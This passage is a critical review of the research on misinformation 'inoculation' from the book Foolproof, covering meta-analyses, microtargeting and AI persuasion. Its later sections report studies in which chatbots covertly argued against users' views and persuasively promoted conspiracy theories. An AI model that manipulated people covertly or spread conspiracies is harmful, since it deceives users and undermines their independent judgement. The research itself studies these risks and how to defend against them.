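Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers were shown a headline and asked which manipulation technique it used, if any. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or has no effect at all. Across 22,632 answers, viewers of the videos recognised the techniques about 5% more often than a control group. The effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.09, was just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The video on false dichotomies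 had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). At about five cents a view, even a small effect could be worth paying for. But every headline in the test used a manipulation technique, so the researchers could not check whether viewers also began to see manipulation in honest headlines.

### Whether a technique is a sign of falsehood

Williams argues in Boston Review that the search for the DNA of misinformation is hopeless because true and false claims do not differ in any intrinsic way. Nobody can tell from the wording of a claim whether fraud decided the 2020 American election, because that depends on what happened to the votes.

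Williams finds four of the six techniques in honest communication. Reliable news outlets try to discredit extremists, and *Foolproof* tries to discredit people who produce misinformation. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is intensely emotional. Feminists and anti-racists have moved people away from the political centre of their day. Some conspiracies are real, as when senior Catholic clergy covered up child abuse. Williams also mentions senior bankers who conspired to shape policy in their own interest after the 2008 financial crisis, an accusation much like the one in the Bitcoin tweet. Cherry-picking is a very effective way to mislead people, but it is missing from DEPICT and hard to detect because the selected facts are true.

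Gordon Pennycook, the psychologist who tested the illusory truth effect on fake headlines, gave van der Linden a similar example in a debate at Harvard in December 2023. On 24 May 2020, The New York Times filled its front page with the names of people who had died of Covid-19, under a headline that called the nearly 100,000 American deaths "an incalculable loss". Pennycook thought some readers probably cried. The headline was true, but someone sceptical about Covid could still see it as emotional manipulation.

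Van der Linden told the Pulitzer Center that this was a valid concern, but that people judge more accurately as they learn several markers of misinformation. He added that readers would be right to find a reputable newspaper a little less credible if it ran an alarmist headline.

His point about several markers is sound in principle, because weak clues can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of stories are false, and that a given marker appears in 60% of false stories and 20% of true ones. A story with this marker then has about a 14% chance of being false, so a story with only one marker, like the Times front page, is still very probably true. With two such markers the chance of being false rises to 32%, and with three to 59%, provided that the markers occur independently.

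The argument only works if the markers are more common in misinformation. Van der Linden has some evidence that they are. His team analysed hundreds of thousands of tweets and found that popular conspiracy theorists expressed more anger, swore more and talked more about other groups than popular science communicators. But science communicators are an easy comparison, because the markers would also have to separate conspiracy theorists from angry campaigners who have their facts right. Williams accepts that inoculation might serve the more modest goal of making people alert to manipulation, but says that the book claims more. Finding a DEPICT technique in a message only changes the odds that the message is misinformation, whereas DNA can identify a virus.

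### Discernment and suspicion

If honest stories also use these techniques, people who learn to distrust the techniques may come to distrust true news too. Psychologists check for this with signal detection theory, which assumes that a reader finds each story plausible to some degree and judges it true if its plausibility exceeds a threshold. True stories seem more plausible on average, but some false stories seem more plausible than some true ones.

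Let H be the share of true news that the reader calls true, and F the share of false news that the reader calls true. Discernment is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false stories, with averages T and U and a standard deviation of 1, then a reader with threshold c has z(H) = T − c and z(F) = U − c. The threshold cancels out in the subtraction, leaving d′ = T − U, the distance between the two averages. The threshold determines the reader's response bias, the general lean towards calling news true or false.

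Suppose someone accepts 84% of true stories and 50% of false ones before playing a game. Their d′ is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. After the game they accept 69% of true stories and 31% of false ones, so their d′ is 0.50 − (−0.50), or about 0.99 again. They are no better at telling true stories from false ones. They reject 69% of the false stories instead of 50% only because they have raised their threshold for accepting any story by half a standard deviation.

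Whether this change helps depends on how much of the news is false. In a feed of 1,000 stories, 50 of them false, the player would reject about 10 more false stories and about 140 more true ones. This worries Williams and Pennycook, who think that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation and that people already tend to be wary of news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that disbelieving the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. In their view, someone who rejects the evidence for Covid-19 vaccines does more harm than someone who thinks 5G masts cause the disease.

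The example also shows why researchers should not simply compare how far ratings fall. Acceptance dropped by 19 percentage points for false news and 15 for true news, although discernment stayed the same. In the video experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues calculated discernment as the difference between average ratings, so a general rise in suspicion could explain some of the gains in their table.

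### The dispute over the evidence

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, all from van der Linden's group. They used each point on the seven-point scale in turn as the threshold, plotted H against F, and measured the area under the curve. This area is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

In the large Bad News dataset, the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among the 13,564 players with complete answers. The choice of headlines may explain this small improvement. The only two true headlines said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, so someone who became more suspicious of everything would probably still have believed them.

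The Tetris experiment used more obscure true tweets, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl, but the original paper left them out of its analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them and found that Bad News had lowered trust in both true and false tweets. The area rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across all five papers, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that was not significant. The tendency to call news false grew significantly more in the game groups (0.57) than in the control groups (0.16). The reanalysis is better evidence that the games increase suspicion than that they do nothing for discernment, because the margin of error for their extra effect on discernment, roughly −0.2 to 0.4, includes a worthwhile benefit.

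*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), by psychologists outside van der Linden's group, reports four replications of the Tetris experiment. Teams of Canadian undergraduates ran them, with 353 student participants in total. Each team used 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Bad News players lowered their ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and of true tweets by 0.51. In one of the four replications, the game reduced belief in false tweets significantly more than belief in true ones. The combined results were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one.

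Hoes, Wojcieszak and colleagues published another independent test in 2024. According to the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford in *Helping people spot misinformation*, they found that inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false. Their paper's title refers more broadly to "prominent misinformation interventions", so it may be less direct evidence about inoculation than the replications by Graham and colleagues.

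A meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, was more encouraging. Inoculated people rated misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information 0.20 standard deviations more credible, so inoculation did not just make them more suspicious of everything. However, they were not significantly less willing to share misinformation.

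Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky then joined three other researchers to answer the criticism using the critics' own method. Their paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improve discernment without making people more suspicious or more credulous overall.

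*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, comes to the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Financial incentives did improve discernment, without making people more suspicious.

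### Why the analyses disagree

The two large meta-analyses disagree partly because they cover different interventions. Simchon and colleagues studied only inoculation. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* compares several methods. Of the 19,260 people in its first analysis, 5,015 received media literacy training and only 729 received inoculation. The full sample of 30,530 includes 2,711 people who received inoculation alone and 1,466 who received it with feedback. The paper's overall result for prebunking therefore comes mostly from other methods, and its estimate for inoculation comes from a small part of the data.

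The researchers also handled the ratings differently from Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. They converted scales into true-or-false answers. Where a scale had a midpoint, they treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded participants with missing values, which removed about 28% of the participants. If a game moves someone from "unsure" to "probably false" on a fake story, this method can miss the change.

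Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the analysis by Simchon and colleagues come from the same extended research group, so pooling them would not remove any flaw they share. The false items might, for example, have clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Training could then improve people's scores without helping them much with real misinformation. Stafford says he has no idea whether there is such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he would not give 33 similar studies 33 times the weight of one independent study that disagrees.

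The five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed also came from this group, so the source of the data cannot explain why their result differs from the newer one. Simchon and colleagues analysed many more experiments, including tests of videos. Their result is good evidence against the charge that inoculation only makes people suspicious, at least for the kind of test items that van der Linden's group uses. It is less clear that the benefit extends to ordinary news. Pennycook's group found that a video about emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique but did not help them tell real news from fake. People did get better at this when the researchers combined such videos with an accuracy prompt, a short message that gets people to consider whether what they are reading is accurate.

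Fazio's trial of nine interventions does not settle the matter either. Inoculation had no clear advantage in discernment. Pennycook told the Pulitzer Center that it had done better than he expected, but he still doubts that it will work as well outside an experiment. Thomas Wood, a political scientist at Ohio State University, said of the nine methods that "all of them work a little bit, but none of them work that well".

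## Social media platforms, microtargeting and AI

The second part of *Foolproof* follows misinformation from ancient Rome to social media. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Foolproof*, this part introduces filter bubbles and echo chambers. A filter bubble is a feed that an algorithm has narrowed to what a user already likes, and an echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions repeated. In the epidemic model, both would keep susceptible people in contact with one another and shield them from corrections.

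Platforms also have a financial motive, because they earn more from advertising when people stay longer. In 2021, van der Linden, Steve Rathje and Jay Van Bavel analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing party raised the odds of a post being shared by about 67%. A platform that ranks posts by engagement will therefore promote hostility even if nobody at the company wants it to.

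The evidence that echo chambers change minds is weaker. During the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims. Their results came out after the book, and the experiment could not test what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once.

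### From Facebook likes to tailored advertisements

In *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, an extract from the chapter on Cambridge Analytica, van der Linden recalls an evening in a Cambridge pub in August 2016. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher about to leave the university, offered to sell him predictions of people's climate opinions based on their Facebook profiles. Van der Linden declined, and Kogan then told him the models were not very accurate anyway. Kogan later became known worldwide for allegedly selling data on 87 million Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's and Ted Cruz's campaigns.

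Psychological targeting, the technique that made the company notorious, starts with digital traces. David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski used a Facebook app that gave people a personality test and asked permission to use their profile data for research. They matched the answers of about 58,000 American volunteers to the pages each person had liked, about 170 on average. A model trained on this kind of data can estimate the personality of someone who hasn't taken the test. Their model identified people's gender correctly 93% of the time and their politics 85% of the time. It predicted personality less accurately, with correlations between predicted and measured scores ranging from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness.

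Van der Linden finds it "pretty scary" that, with about 300 likes, the model could judge people's personality better than their spouses did. But the comparison may mostly reflect how badly spouses do. Suppose an advertiser only wants to know whether someone belongs to the more extraverted or the less extraverted half of the population. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of r raises this to

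1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.29 gives 59%, and 0.43 gives 64%. Van der Linden's own rough estimate is higher, at 67% to 73%, though even he calls 70% "not particularly good".

The last step is to write a different message for each type of person. Facebook does not let advertisers select people by personality, so Sandra Matz, working with Kosinski and Stillwell, selected them by likes associated with a trait, such as "Making People Laugh" for extraverts and "Battlestar Galactica" for introverts. In a campaign for a British beauty retailer, the extraverts' advertisement showed a woman dancing, while the introverts' said "Beauty doesn't have to shout." *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reported up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases when the advertisement matched the person's personality.

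These percentage increases are from a very low base. The beauty campaign reached over three million people and produced nearly 400 purchases, or about 13 per 100,000 people, so a 50% increase means only a few extra sales per 100,000. Facebook's software also selects who within an audience sees an advertisement, so the people who saw the matching and mismatching versions were not random samples.

For politics, van der Linden relies on two smaller experiments. His colleague Lee de Wit showed about 400 British Remain supporters arguments for leaving the European Union, and they found the arguments more credible when the wording suited their personality. But de Wit measured personality with a quiz, which avoided the difficult step of inferring it from online behaviour. Dutch researchers included that step in 2020 by building an imitation of Facebook and using an algorithm to identify 75 introverts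 and 81 extraverts from what participants wrote on their profiles. Intentions to vote for the Dutch green party were about 35% higher when the text around its advertisement matched the reader's personality. Van der Linden calls this "clear causal evidence that political microtargeting works", at least in a semi-realistic setting. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 156 people's stated intentions after a single advertisement.

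*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of the whole chain from digital traces to behaviour. Across 41 studies, digital traces predicted only about 5% of the variance in personality, and tailoring messages to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. Once the researchers controlled for flaws in the studies, the combined effect was close to zero.

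The two weak steps compound each other. Explaining 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which would place 57% of people in the correct half of the distribution for a trait. An advertiser would then send the right message to 57 people in 100, instead of the 50 expected by chance, and gain only about a seventh of the benefit of perfect knowledge. That benefit is itself negligible, so the targeting would achieve very little.

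Perla and colleagues studied consumers, and their result does not apply to campaigns that target people by age, location or party. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They found that AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that customised messages worked much better than a single generic one. In the extract, van der Linden argues against the view that the uproar over Cambridge Analytica was overblown, but the later evidence suggests that it was.

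### The book, deepfakes and language models

The machine learning in this chapter predicts people's traits rather than generating text. The Kara.Reviews reviewer, a teacher who read an advance copy, found only brief remarks on deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) and nothing on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's absence is unsurprising, since OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks before the book was published in Britain.

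Van der Linden's laboratory had already used a language model to write fake headlines. He told Columbia Journalism Review in June 2023 that "we actually used ChatGPT before it was cool", but in a WIRED essay the following January he correctly called the model GPT-2. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023), which van der Linden co-wrote, describes the use of GPT-2, an earlier and much weaker OpenAI model. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the test, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, calls the model "ChatGPT version 2", which probably explains the mix-up.

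The researchers wanted false headlines that nobody could have seen before. They gave GPT-2 examples from conspiracy-belief questionnaires and from their own DEPICT headlines, had it generate thousands more, and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. Adding real headlines from sources such as Reuters and Pew Research gave them a pool of 413. Experts cut the pool to 100, and 409 Americans sorted these into real and fake. The researchers then analysed the answers statistically to find ten real and ten fake headlines that separated good judges from poor ones.

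This design corrects a weakness of the early Bad News experiments, which included few true headlines, and measures distrust and naivety separately. But the fake headlines count as false because a machine made them up and experts classified them as fake, not because anyone fact-checked them in the usual way. One of them, "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals", names no country, official or year. When YouGov gave a slightly modified version of the test to 1,516 Americans in April 2023, 46% called this headline real. It's hard to be sure they were wrong, because some official somewhere may well have done this.

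In YouGov's figures, younger adults trailed older adults by more in recognising real headlines than fake ones, although the university announced that young people were the most vulnerable to fake news. Adults under 45 recognised six of the ten fake headlines on average, and older adults seven. For real headlines, the averages were six and eight. Only 55% of the younger group believed a true report that Hyatt would remove small bottles from its hotel bathrooms, compared with 72% of older adults. Training that makes people more suspicious could lead them to disbelieve more real news.

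### How persuasive AI is

Van der Linden told Columbia Journalism Review that AI would help both sides and that "it will always be a race". In 2025 he, his critic Gordon Pennycook and 19 others wrote a paper on how malicious swarms of AI agents could threaten democracy. Large trials have since examined both the danger and the remedy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in ratings compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

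| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups. Whether those claims were true mattered little, and people could hardly tell. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt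 their partner had made things up.

The AI also raised more real money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Compared with the control group, people gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI and 7 pence after talking to a fundraiser. But most of the effect on political attitudes wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

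These participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

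Van der Linden's main worry about microtargeting is that people cannot defend themselves against persuasion they do not know about, but hidden persuasion hardly worked in this experiment. This may be because the policy seldom came up, so the result does not show that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. It does suggest that a covert persuader will struggle to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that there is no evidence yet that AI persuasion has an effect outside studies.

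### Using AI against misinformation

Van der Linden hopes that AI can also mass-produce prebunks. He told Columbia Journalism Review that ChatGPT "understands inoculation well" and writes them efficiently. He and researchers at Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis later tested this on 4,293 registered American voters in August 2024. Prebunks written with the help of a language model reduced belief in specific election myths, and the effect lasted at least a week. Using a model makes fact-based inoculation less laborious, though someone still has to anticipate each claim.

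AI has also made debunking more effective, which complicates the book's case for acting early. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to GPT-4, which replied with counter-evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. Unlike a human fact-checker writing one article for everybody, the chatbot can address the evidence each person finds convincing.

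*Just the Facts* (2026) examines why this works. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and the chatbot did clearly worse only when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Cutting the conversation from about 1,226 words to 588 made no clear difference, nor did telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Facts from a chatbot apparently persuade some people like the conspiracy-minded uncle in Aschwanden's review, even after they have encountered the misinformation.

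The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the ones promoting the theory as more informative. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, although the continued influence effect would suggest that some of it should remain. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

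### Warnings and technique training

There is good evidence that a warning alone can protect people from persuasive chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the chatbots' effect on political attitudes by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy questions, reports a similar benefit from disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent.

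A warning is the first half of an inoculation, without the weakened dose, so these trials support only part of van der Linden's method. They also don't show whether warned people become more discerning. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether the warning also blocks accurate information. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the AI's intention did not stop it from reducing conspiracy beliefs. If that holds more widely, people who know they face a persuader may still accept strong evidence. But the two studies used different warnings and topics. Orchinik and Rand used contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

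It is unknown whether training people to recognise manipulation techniques would help them resist a persuasive chatbot, and no published trial appears to have tested this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static material such as headlines. A chatbot can mix helpful and manipulative replies, and the user has to respond as the conversation goes on. *AI Watchdog* and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead explore interfaces that expose manipulation during the conversation.

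DEPICT may also not transfer well to chatbots. The AI in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded people by making many claims, and it used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. Someone looking for outrage, trolling or talk of secret plots would find little to object to. They would need to notice what the chatbot had left out, or that one of its 37 or so claims was wrong, and a short game can hardly teach people to do that for every subject.

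### YouTube and the responsibility of platforms

Van der Linden prefers to reach large numbers of people by putting prebunks on the platforms themselves. Undark reported that YouTube did not use the videos his group had developed with Google, although according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a field experiment on YouTube showed inoculation videos to about 5.4 million users. Both accounts can be true if Undark meant that YouTube did not build the videos into its service, because the experiment used advertising slots, which any organisation can buy. Google's Jigsaw unit later ran prebunking advertisements in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in 2022, in Germany in 2023, and in several EU countries before the 2024 European elections.

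The difference matters because an advertising campaign ends when its budget does, and people forget prebunks within weeks. A campaign also leaves the platform's design unchanged, so Google can pay for a video about emotional manipulation while YouTube continues to recommend whatever keeps people watching. Critics object that prebunking makes individuals responsible for a problem that companies create and profit from.

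Van der Linden replies that structural measures are needed too, alongside inoculation. When the university launched the test, his colleague Rakoen Maertens said that "algorithms and platform design" need an urgent rethink. The two approaches are compatible in principle, but a company under pressure to change its algorithms has an obvious interest in offering educational videos instead. Van der Linden's collaboration with Google therefore makes the objection harder to dismiss, even if his own position is reasonable.

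The case for acting on the supplier is even stronger for chatbots. People could not pick out the false claims in a persuasive conversation, and a single instruction to be accurate made a chatbot much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A malicious operator would leave that instruction out, though, leaving users with only their own defences.
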